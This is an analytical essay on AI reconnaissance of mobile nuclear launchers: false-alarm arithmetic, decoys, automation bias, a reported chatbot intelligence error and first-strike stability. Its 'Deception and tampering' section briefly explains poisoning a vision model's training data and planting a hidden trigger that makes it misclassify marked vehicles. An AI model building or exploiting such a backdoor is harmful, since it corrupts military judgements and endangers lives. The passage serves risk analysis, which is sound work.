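The evidence on labour saved is better. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research organisation, used machine learning to search trade records for companies that might be involved in illicit nuclear deals. According to Shaw and colleagues, automated data preparation saved hundreds of analyst hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work had. Machine learning helped find 50 new leads in a set of more than four million records.

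An assessor would also want to know how many of the 50 leads turned out to be actual violations. The study provides little evidence about how well software would find camouflaged launchers in radar images. But it did compare the software with human work on the same kind of task, and most claims about military AI lack such a comparison.

The useful measures for monitoring an agreement are the violations found, the time taken to find them and the number of false accusations. Hruby and Miller rate such monitoring as a significant benefit, and it is probably the least controversial use of AI reconnaissance, though its value depends on there being an agreement to monitor.

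Crew safety is easy to count in principle. Analysts can multiply the number of crewed flights the system replaces by the expected deaths per flight. When a US stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011, the United States lost secret technology but no pilot. Only part of this benefit comes from AI, because a person on the ground can fly a drone by remote control. AI adds safety where jamming would block that control and force a state to send a crew instead. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, quotes a Pentagon promise that experimental drones will "put fewer people in the line of fire", but warns that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

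### Compared with what?

A state that rejects an AI tool will still have satellites and analysts, so the analysis should count only what the tool adds beyond what the state could achieve without it. Suppose analysts now find 70% of the launchers visible in a week's images, and the new software would raise that to 85%. The software adds 15 percentage points to present practice, though it would appear to add 85 if the baseline were no reconnaissance. If the same money would pay for extra analysts who could reach 80%, the software's advantage is only 5 points. The harm from frightening an adversary does not shrink in the same way, so a poorly chosen baseline can reverse the result of the analysis.

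| Benefit | What to measure | An alternative to beat |
|---|---|---|
| More time to decide | Minutes left after the first reliable report | A policy of not launching on warning |
| Fewer false alarms | Alarms reaching leaders, at an equal rate of missed attacks | A second type of sensor, or a plainer display |
| Earlier notice of preparations | Hours or days by which leaders act sooner | More analysts, or better-organised data |
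| Monitoring of agreements | Violations found, delay and false accusations | Inspections and exchanges of data |
| Safer crews | Expected deaths avoided per year | Satellites, or drones under remote control |

Some of the alternatives cost very little. The Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike" when its sensors had detected only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reporting only the flash would make automation bias less likely, although operators would then need an extra step to interpret it. Other alternatives require a change of policy. Hruby and Miller describe a retired US admiral's proposal under which a president would choose a response while missiles seemed to be in flight, but forces would carry it out only after sensors had confirmed several nuclear explosions and some hours had passed. A false alarm would then not cause a launch,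 regardless of the software's quality. This would work only for a state whose forces and communications could survive the first explosions.

Skilled people can also do more than advocates of AI sometimes imply. Shaw and colleagues recount how a team led by Jeffrey Lewis, a US arms control researcher, found what appeared to be North Korea's main assembly plant for missile launchers. The team noticed an unusual arrangement of windows in a 2013 propaganda video, built a model of the building with free software and matched it to satellite images. AI might now do parts of this faster, so an assessor should credit it with the time saved rather than the whole discovery.

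Defence buyers already make some comparisons of this kind. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same story, lists the requirements. The system must show results within five seconds of receiving new data, and ideally within two. Developers must also show that it is much faster and more accurate than existing systems at detecting and classifying threats and at identifying their source.

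That compares the software with present practice but not with the best alternative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported that the same Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, asked industry in February 2026 for low-cost sensors that could track missiles and distinguish decoys from real threats. Clearer data might remove some of the confusion the software is meant to resolve. A full analysis would estimate the cost of each option and of the two combined.

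Balakrishnan and colleagues set out to compare building an AI warning system inside government with buying one or keeping the human-led process. They found a traditional cost-benefit analysis difficult because much of the technology did not yet exist, so they offered rough costs based on estimates for new US military space organisations. The first phase, organising the data, might cost $10–60 million a year after set-up. A later phase with many specialised models might cost $240–460 million a year. They also note that better data would help many other kinds of intelligence work. An assessor should therefore consider paying for the first phase alone and giving the results to human analysts.

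Their study also lists the "opportunity costs" of not adopting AI, including missed warnings and ground lost to China. These are legitimate concerns, but most of them are the benefits of adoption restated as losses. An analysis would double-count earlier warning if it included it as a benefit of deploying AI and its absence as a cost of not deploying.

### Who gains?

The United States and Russia are each safer if the other's warning system produces fewer false alarms. By contrast, a state that finds its adversary's launchers gains partly by making that adversary less secure. Analysts can separate the two kinds of benefit by asking whether a government would be content for its adversary to have the same tool. If not, the analysis should record the benefit as one-sided and assume that the adversary will try to cancel it.

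Sometimes one system provides both earlier warning and a military advantage. In Hruby and Miller's example, the United States builds sensors and AI to track Russian hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radars detect late. US officials would see the system as a source of earlier warning, which is stabilising, but Russian officials would see it as a step toward shooting down missiles they want for getting past US defences.

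The design of a monitoring tool can affect how much it helps inspectors relative to attackers. Inspectors checking a limit on launchers need to know how many there are, while an attacker needs to know where each one is now. One of NTI's interviewees imagined radio tags on nuclear weapons, combined with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The weapons' owner could prove that they were in a declared area without giving their exact positions. A satellite tool that published only monthly counts would be less reassuring, since the tool's owner could secretly keep the coordinates.

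NTI's 2021 comparison shows how easily a broad category can hide this distinction. Hruby and Miller charted uses of AI by benefit and risk, and coloured each by its likely effect on strategic stability. They rated reliable communications, including cyber defence, best, with high benefit, low risk and a stabilising effect. They rated automated retaliation the riskiest and most destabilising use. They judged that early warning and decision support had real benefits but needed careful study.

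The chart has no numerical scale, so its ratings reflect the authors' judgement rather than measurement. It also puts the detection of missiles in flight and the detection of mobile missiles before launch in the same early-warning box, although the paper's text treats them differently. The paper describes AI used with current early-warning sensors as probably stabilising if states manage the risks. Spotting launch preparations could give leaders useful notice, but the paper describes the ability to observe mobile missiles as destabilising because of how states with small arsenals might react. The launcher-spotting model could be classed as early warning, decision support or treaty monitoring (which the paper discusses separately), so its rating would depend on which label its sponsor chose.

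### Damage limitation

Damage limitation is the hardest benefit to classify. It is the attempt to reduce the harm a state suffers in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they can be used. Its advocates argue that deterrence may fail, and that a government should have the means to save millions of its citizens if it does. Many add that allies will trust a protector more if it is less exposed to retaliation. On this view, better tracking of enemy launchers is a benefit even if the adversary strongly opposes it.

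Critics count the same capability as a harm, because it gives the watched state a reason to fire early and may tempt the watching state to strike before its advantage disappears. The two sides can agree on how well the software works and still disagree about whether it is a benefit.

Advocates and critics disagree partly about what to hold constant. Advocates usually assume a war has already begun, while critics ask how the capability changes the chance of war. The analysis should count the effect on both the deaths in a war and the chance of one. AI reconnaissance that halved the deaths in a nuclear war would save no lives on average if it made that war at least twice as likely. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate these figures.

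The analysis should measure the benefit by the reduction in deaths, which may bear little relation to the number of launchers found. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead, and better tracking raises the chance of destroying each launcher from 80% to 90%. Against 20 launchers, the average number of surviving launchers falls from four to two, which could spare two cities. Against 300, it falls from 60 to 30. Both figures are within the range that Glaser considers catastrophic, although 30 fewer warheads would still save many lives. Damage limitation is therefore most plausible as a benefit against a small arsenal such as North Korea's.

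## How can the AI be wrong, and how often?

Damage limitation, like the other possible benefits, depends on the software's reports being accurate. They can be wrong because developers had few real examples to train on, conditions differ from those in the training data, an adversary has deceived the software, or a language model has made something up. The people who read the reports may also believe them too readily. Researchers have measured some of these problems, but mostly with ordinary military vehicles rather than nuclear launchers in a crisis. Because launchers are rare, even very accurate software can produce many false alarms for each launcher it finds.

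### A million tiles and a hundred launchers

Suppose a system divides satellite images of a country into one million tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles. The analysts receive 95 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 9% of the reports are right. The manufacturer could still truthfully report 99.9% accuracy, because the system classified that share of all tiles correctly.

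The same result follows from the odds. Before the scan, the odds that a given tile contains a launcher are about 1 to 10,000 (this starting frequency is called the base rate). The system flags 95% of tiles with a launcher and 0.1% of tiles without one, so a flag raises the odds 950-fold, but only to about 1 to 10.5. For half the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one empty tile in 10,500.

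The system could still be useful. At one minute per tile, an analyst could check all 1,095 reports in about 18 hours, whereas searching the million tiles by eye would take nearly two years without a break. The danger arises when somebody acts on a report before anyone has checked it.

If the first sensor is a camera, a second sensor such as a radar can do much of the checking. If the radar has the same error rates as the camera, and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true reports and only one of the 1,000 false ones. About 99% of the confirmed reports are then right, but requiring both sensors to agree means the system misses ten launchers instead of five. An armed force that acted on a flag from either sensor would miss almost none, but it would have about 2,000 false reports.

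Most of that gain depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. Both sensors may feed software that was trained on the same pictures or relies on the same old map. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which three US senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, Iran. The material the senators released did not independently establish the failure, but a similar one is easy to imagine near a missile base. If the map shows a military depot where there is now a sawmill, the software may mistake the sawmill's lorries for launchers in both the camera and the radar images.

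The table gives the effect of such shared errors in the million-tile example.

| Share of the camera's false reports that also fool the radar for a shared reason | False reports that pass both | Doubly confirmed reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 11 | 89% |
| 10% | 101 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |

An adversary can do similar damage even if the software has no shared fault. Suppose the adversary sets out 200 decoys that look like launchers to both camera and radar, and each sensor flags 95% of them. About 180 decoys pass both checks, along with the 90 real launchers, so only a third of the confirmed reports are right. Adding another sensor would not help if the same decoys fooled it.

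### Too few examples, and unfamiliar conditions

The 95% and 0.1% in the example are invented, and real figures are hard to obtain. Developers can rarely get many pictures of even ordinary military vehicles, because armed forces restrict access to operational images and cannot photograph every vehicle in every setting. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, examined how far artificial pictures could make up for this shortage. They collected 959 photographs of 15 vehicle types from the web and trained a detector on either 8 or 24 photographs of each type. They used the same photographs to adapt an image generator, which then produced 150 artificial pictures per type for further training.

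On 449 real test photographs, the artificial pictures raised the detector's score by up to 8.0% when it had only eight real photographs of each type. The score reflects both how many vehicles the detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Controlling the vehicle's outline and pose in the artificial pictures raised the score further with eight real photographs, but not with 24. Developers could use the same technique for a foreign missile launcher, but the artificial pictures would repeat any mistake the developers make about what it looks like. The generator is also unlikely to produce a cover that the launcher's crews use but nobody has photographed.

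Software can also fail on a familiar vehicle in an unfamiliar setting. *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO study (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), tested a general image-recognition model without training it further on military vehicles. The model sorted 289 pictures of vehicles, cut from three public videos from Ukraine, into categories such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. A purpose-built system would presumably do better, since they wanted errors to study and did not try to build a good classifier. But a tester who had seen only the first and third videos would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on the second.

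Aerial images have the same problem. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors get worse when the lighting, camera angle, road layout or mix of vehicles changes. The team, which included US Army researchers, used artificial images to adapt detectors to new areas, and the adapted detectors scored 4–23% higher than detectors trained only on the original area. The method needs some images of the new area, which are easier to get for a city than for a missile brigade in wartime.

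Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, also struggle with poor images. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test built from rare satellite scenes, includes images with added noise and images with parts hidden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on both, with about 80% on the noisy images and 82% on the partly hidden ones, where many other models scored 40–60% or lower. Newer models may well do better, but reconnaissance would still have to identify partly hidden objects, such as launchers deliberately placed under trees.

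Software can sometimes detect when new drone images no longer resemble the data an AI was trained on. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three free tools for doing this. They differed in what they detected and in how much processing time they needed, which matters on a small aircraft with little computing power. A warning from such a tool would give analysts a reason to distrust the launcher reports, but it would not correct them.

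None of these scores can replace the 0.1% in the million-tile example. The two TNO test sets consist of pictures of vehicles, so they reveal little about how often the software would report a launcher in empty forest. That rate is fairly easy to measure, because empty forest is plentiful. If the software makes no false report on 3,000 varied tiles, testers can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate there is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that it finds at least 95% of launchers, they would need 59 images of launchers and no misses. Those images would also have to resemble those the satellite will take in a crisis, so pictures from military parades would be unsuitable.

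### Deception and tampering

Testers can measure the rate at which software makes ordinary mistakes, but deception has no such rate because the adversary decides when to use it and may hold back its best countermeasures in peacetime.

Hiding part of a vehicle is the simplest deception, and the *RRS-10K* scores for partly hidden objects give some idea of the effect. They probably understate it, because an adversary would look for the covering that worked best against a particular system.

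Tampering with the software or its training data is harder to arrange and to detect. Fokkinga and colleagues took their photographs from the web, as many developers do. When a detector learns a vehicle type from only eight pictures, an adversary who slipped in one mislabelled picture would control an eighth of the training data for that type. Careful developers would probably notice a wrong label among eight pictures, but not necessarily one among millions. Alblas and colleagues point out that someone who buys a model may know little about its training data.

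A hidden trigger would be worse. An adversary could train the model to behave normally unless a vehicle has a certain pattern on its roof, and then to classify that vehicle as a lorry. Ordinary tests would miss this because none of the test vehicles would have the pattern. If the same model processed images from several satellites, it would make the same error on all of them, so adding another satellite would not help.

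### Invented content

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things their evidence does not support. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images, including some on counting and location. The benchmark treats any statement the image does not support as a hallucination, rather than checking only whether the answer is correct. This standard is sensible for intelligence work because a model might correctly count eight launchers and then add, without evidence, that their crews are preparing to leave.

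*RRS-10K* includes a narrower test, in which models must reject descriptions of objects that are not in the image. The best model scored 99.35%. GPT-5.4 scored 88.65%, below the older GPT-4o at 94.43%, so a newer model does not necessarily invent fewer objects. If the best model's 0.65% failure rate carried over to a search of a million tiles, it would invent about 6,500 objects.

An analyst can check a model's description of an image by looking at the image. It is harder to check a conclusion that the model drew from cargo records, intercepted messages and public websites together, because the analyst has to go back through all of them.

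### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with the episode.

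The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed account of CNN's story. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

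The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. This familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

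Officials did not closely examine the underlying intelligence until shortly before the planned boarding. They then discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. (The Jerusalem Post credits the discovery to a Special Operations Command analyst, but Ynet and Schuler credit officials.) CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

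No US official has confirmed the story on the record in these accounts. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a request for comment. One anonymous source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

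CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. The three senators who raised the Minab strike asked inspectors general to investigate both cases. They wanted standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No check can guarantee that, but requiring reports to disclose the use of AI might have prompted an earlier review of the report in the ship case.

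The episode concerned intelligence reporting about a ship's cargo. The chatbot was not being used to monitor China's nuclear forces, and nothing in these accounts suggests that China put those forces on alert. The episode is relevant to reconnaissance because a similar chain links a satellite image to a commander's summary. We cannot estimate an error rate from it, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

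### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Officials caught the cargo error because they eventually went back to the evidence. Automation bias makes people less likely to do so. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had been extensively tested.

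The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to prove such advice wrong. The 9% appears to be a share of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was designed to be wrong about half the time, so the civilians probably followed closer to a fifth of its wrong recommendations.

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help.

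The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to take advice, so skill might explain much of the difference. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey, and the advice they received was wrong far more often than advice from any system an armed force would knowingly use. Earlier research that the paper cites found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so better software could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

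People may be more careful when they are doing real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their field. But Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton School in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

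People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. If more than nine in ten of the launcher-spotting system's reports are false, analysts may likewise learn to dismiss them all, including the 95 that are true.

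### Is a human check enough?

The usual example given for keeping a person in charge is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real US attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Both considerations came from outside the satellite system, so his judgement served as a second, largely independent check.

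It was still a close decision, and another officer with the same doubts might have passed the alarm on. A software rule that five missiles are too few for an attack would have correctly rejected the alarm that night, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. In the *Vincennes* case, by contrast, the machine was right and the people were wrong. We can't tell from two famous incidents whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

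The value of a human check depends on what the reviewer can see and how much time they have. An analyst looking at the same blurred image as the software may make the same mistake. In the million-tile example, a reviewer who approved 95% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones would get the same result as the table's third row, with fewer than half of the approved reports correct. If haste led the reviewer to approve 50% of the false reports, only about 15% of the approved reports would be correct.

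The officials who stopped the boarding had time to trace the claim about the cargo back to a chatbot. Reconnaissance often allows that much time, so a required check by someone with access to the original data is a strong safeguard there. In a missile attack, leaders would have only minutes to decide, and the analysts advising them would have even less. A human check could then catch a false report only if the checker already had separate evidence at hand, such as a recent radar reading.

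## How might an adversary respond to being watched more closely?

If the launcher-spotting system never made a mistake, it would locate all twelve of the brigade's launchers every hour, in any weather. The state that owns the launchers would then have more to fear than before, and safeguards against error would not help. It might hide or disperse its launchers, build more weapons, adopt launch on warning, delegate the authority to launch, attack the sensors or strike first. States have done several of these things, but there is little evidence that AI reconnaissance was the reason.

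### Why an accurate system can raise the risk

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general at the research organisation RAND, tried to measure part of this danger in the 1980s. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Kent and David Thaler published an index of this stability in 1989, and Kent explains it in his 2008 memoir for RAND.

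The index starts with the cost of a nuclear war to each side. For State A, the cost is

*C*(A) = *D*(A) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(B)),

where *D* is the share of a state's people, war industry, leadership and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage that A failed to inflict on B. Kent gave it a weight of only 0.3 because a state would care more about limiting its own losses. Each side has one cost if it strikes first and another if it strikes second, and the index combines all four:

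Index = (A's cost first ÷ A's cost second) × (B's cost first ÷ B's cost second).

A value of 1 means that neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 is completely unstable.

Suppose that whichever state strikes first suffers 70% damage and inflicts 80%. Its cost is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, while the state that strikes second has a cost of 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.89. State A then acquires a perfect launcher tracker. If A strikes first, it now destroys so many launchers that B's retaliation does only 30% damage. Finally, B disperses its launchers, which raises that figure to 60%. (The table rounds all values.)

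| Situation | A's cost first, second | A's ratio | B's cost first, second | B's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tracker | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| A has the tracker | 0.36, 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.76, 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B disperses its launchers | 0.66, 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Kent reasoned that the expected cost of waiting is the cost of striking second multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks, so striking first has a lower expected cost only when that chance exceeds the ratio. Before the tracker, this threshold is 85% for both states. Afterwards it is 75% for B and only 40% for A, so in this example the tracker increases its owner's incentive to strike first much more than that of the state it watches. B can make the same calculation, and will worry about A accordingly. Kent quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who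 argued that an enemy's "manifest invulnerability to our first strike could be to our advantage" because it would relieve the enemy of a reason to strike first.

Kent used the index to compare forces and did not think its absolute value revealed much. The index also leaves out stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which belong to crisis stability and which Kent did not believe anyone could quantify. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a note from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, adds that the choice of formula is partly arbitrary. The ratio of the costs of striking first and second usually gives similar answers to the difference between them. An index based only on the cost of striking second, which some Russian analysts used, gives very different answers from both. Two governments using different formulas could therefore agree on what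 a tracker does but disagree about how dangerous it is.

Accuracy can matter a great deal in Canavan's model, which gives each side 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece. When an attacking warhead has a 40% chance of destroying its target, striking first costs about as much as striking second. As that chance approaches certainty, the cost of striking first falls to roughly a quarter of the cost of striking second. Better tracking would raise a warhead's chance of destroying a mobile launcher.

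### Hide, disperse and build

A state that hides or disperses its weapons must believe that the adversary knows where they are now and would lose track of them if they moved. States were already responding this way long before modern AI, by putting missiles on trucks and submarines. Dispersal increases stability by Kent's measure, and in the table it restores most of the stability that the tracker removed. Kent recommended that US and Soviet leaders regard dispersal early in a crisis as stabilising, although most people think that putting forces on alert makes war more likely.

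James Acton (2018), however, warns in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* that the United States might misread an adversary's dispersal of mobile missiles as aggression. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* adds that the watching state might attack before the weapons had moved.

These views are compatible. Kent compared forces before and after dispersal, while the danger lies in the hours when they are dispersing. Software that predicts departures would make those hours more dangerous, because the watching state would know that its best chance to strike was about to pass. Kent also preferred forces that are always hard to hit over forces that leaders must first order out of their bases.

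A watched state has reason to build more weapons if it believes it can add them faster than the other side can find and hit them. Su and colleagues report that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and attribute this largely to emerging technologies such as AI. That attribution is a broad claim about many programmes, most of which began for several reasons.

The most direct Chinese evidence in their report comes from a 2018 paper by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. It describes China and Russia as increasingly worried that technology for tracking mobile launchers will threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity". The paper is about future technology and is not an official statement of either government's views.

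China has since built many more missile silos. Satellites can easily find them, but an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. The silos would therefore make sense if China had lost some confidence in its mobile launchers, but they would make just as much sense if it wanted to launch on warning or have a larger arsenal.

Pakistan has worked on fitting several warheads to one medium-range missile. Su and colleagues attribute this partly to Indian missile defences that use AI to help intercept missiles in flight, not to find them on the ground. Putting several warheads on one missile also means that they are all lost if the missile is destroyed on the ground. In Canavan's model, striking first cost about as much as striking second when missiles carried one warhead, but only about 0.6 times as much when they carried three. Kent and colleagues likewise concluded that the type and posture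 of forces matter more to first-strike stability than their number.

### Launch sooner, or let others launch

A state that adopts launch on warning must believe both that its weapons would not survive an attack and that its sensors can detect one reliably and in time. Closer surveillance by an adversary affects only the first belief. A state with poor radars might feel just as exposed but have no warning on which to launch.

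China is again the most discussed case. US officials cite its new silos as evidence of a shift toward launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that the country could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) thought China was more likely to adopt launch on warning temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day.

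Some observers think India is also moving this way. It has put Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep warheads attached, and has reportedly negotiated with Russia for long-range warning radars. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet linked AI directly to these efforts.

Launch on warning would score well on Kent's index, because an attacker cannot destroy missiles that have already been launched. But the index has no term for the risk of launching on a false alarm, so an assessor who relied on it alone would count a dangerous posture as an improvement.

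India's BrahMos strike of May 2025 on the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, shows how short the time for judgement can be. Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess the incoming missile, according to an adviser to its prime minister quoted in India's *Economic Times* that July. This single account comes from a government with an interest in portraying the strike as reckless, and it does not establish when Pakistani radars first detected the missile.

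The evidence that AI played a part in the episode is also weak. Su and colleagues cite a blog post from a Pakistani research centre to support the claim that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition. Even if they did, Pakistan was short of time because the missile was fast and the distance short, and it would have had no more time if the guidance system had been an ordinary one. The episode provides no evidence about AI reconnaissance of nuclear forces. It may still encourage more use of AI, since Su and colleagues think it gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate parts of its response.

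A state would delegate launch authority only if it feared that an attack could kill its leaders or cut their communications before they gave an order. A system that tracked leaders and command posts would therefore do more to encourage delegation than one that tracked launchers. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, is a precedent, but it long predates modern AI. No public evidence shows that any state has delegated launch authority because of AI reconnaissance.

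A state's temptation to delegate the launch decision would probably depend partly on who can order a strike. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, a single leader can order a nuclear strike in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require the approval of a collective body. A committee takes longer to assemble, so short warning would be a bigger problem for it. Scharre and Depp (2026) point out in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out delegating the launch decision to a machine, but not to a military officer such as a colonel.

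### Attack the sensors

A watched state might attack the satellites, drones or data links that reveal its launchers. To do so, it would have to believe that the attack would blind the watching state, at least for a while, and that the watching state would not take it as the opening of a nuclear war. Acton's work on entanglement explains why the second belief could be wrong.

Acton discusses command, control, communication and intelligence systems, many of which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, either side might attack such a system to win the conventional fight, which would also unintentionally weaken the other side's nuclear operations. Acton calls these "incidental attacks" and describes three ways they could lead to nuclear use.

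One risk is misinterpreted warning. Suppose US missile defences are shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe, and Russia attacks the US early-warning system to weaken those defences. US officials might conclude that Russia was preparing for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

The United States might also fear losing its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war. It would need reconnaissance to locate China's mobile missiles, and early-warning sensors to direct its own defences. If China began destroying those sensors, US leaders might think they had to act while they could still find the missiles. Acton calls this the closing of the "damage-limitation window". It matters most for AI reconnaissance because the better the tracking system, the more its owner stands to lose when the sensors fail.

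The remaining path is crisis instability, which Acton considers the most likely result of US attacks on Chinese or Russian systems. The state under attack may think strikes on its nuclear forces will follow. If China had adopted launch on warning, losing its warning sensors could convince its leaders that they must use their missiles or lose them.

In all of these cases, Acton thinks US leaders would be more likely to threaten nuclear use, or to attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia with conventional weapons, than to use nuclear weapons. Those steps could widen a war that both sides had tried to keep limited. However, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems, which Acton calls disproportionate.

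No war between these powers has tested the argument. Their military doctrines support its starting point, since all three appear to increasingly emphasize attacking an opponent's command and intelligence systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian nuclear-related targets, including strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had no reason to expect a disarming strike to follow.

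Russia's revised nuclear doctrine, approved in November 2024, puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a condition for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones. Chernavskikh and Palayer think this reflects Russia's concern about drone incursions during the war. Two of the attacks on bomber bases that they cite, in March and June 2025, came too late to have caused the change. AI was only one of the technologies in some of the drones, and the revision reflects fear of attack from the air more than fear of software that finds launchers. Still, it shows that a state can respond to a new technology by widening its nuclear threats, which is faster and cheaper than building silos.

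### Strike first

A state that strikes first must believe that an attack on it is very likely, that too few of its weapons would survive, and that using them now would leave it better off than waiting. Closer surveillance can strengthen its belief that too few weapons would survive, but is weak evidence that an attack is coming. In the numerical example, even if State A had a perfect tracker, State B would still need to think an attack was at least 75% likely to strike first.

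Evidence of behaviour is weakest for a nuclear first strike, because no state has launched one against another nuclear power. Loss cites an account of US leaders discussing a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces during the 1961 Berlin crisis, which at least shows that governments consider the option. Loss also wrote in 2019 that no country had ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, but Ukraine's later attacks on Russian bomber bases make that record less reassuring.

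A committee of the UK's House of Lords acknowledged in 2023 that AI might threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that states that adopt military AI may become bolder about targeting an opponent's nuclear forces. These are reasoned judgements about what states might do, and they fit the example, in which the tracker's owner is more tempted to attack.

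### Which tools provoke most?

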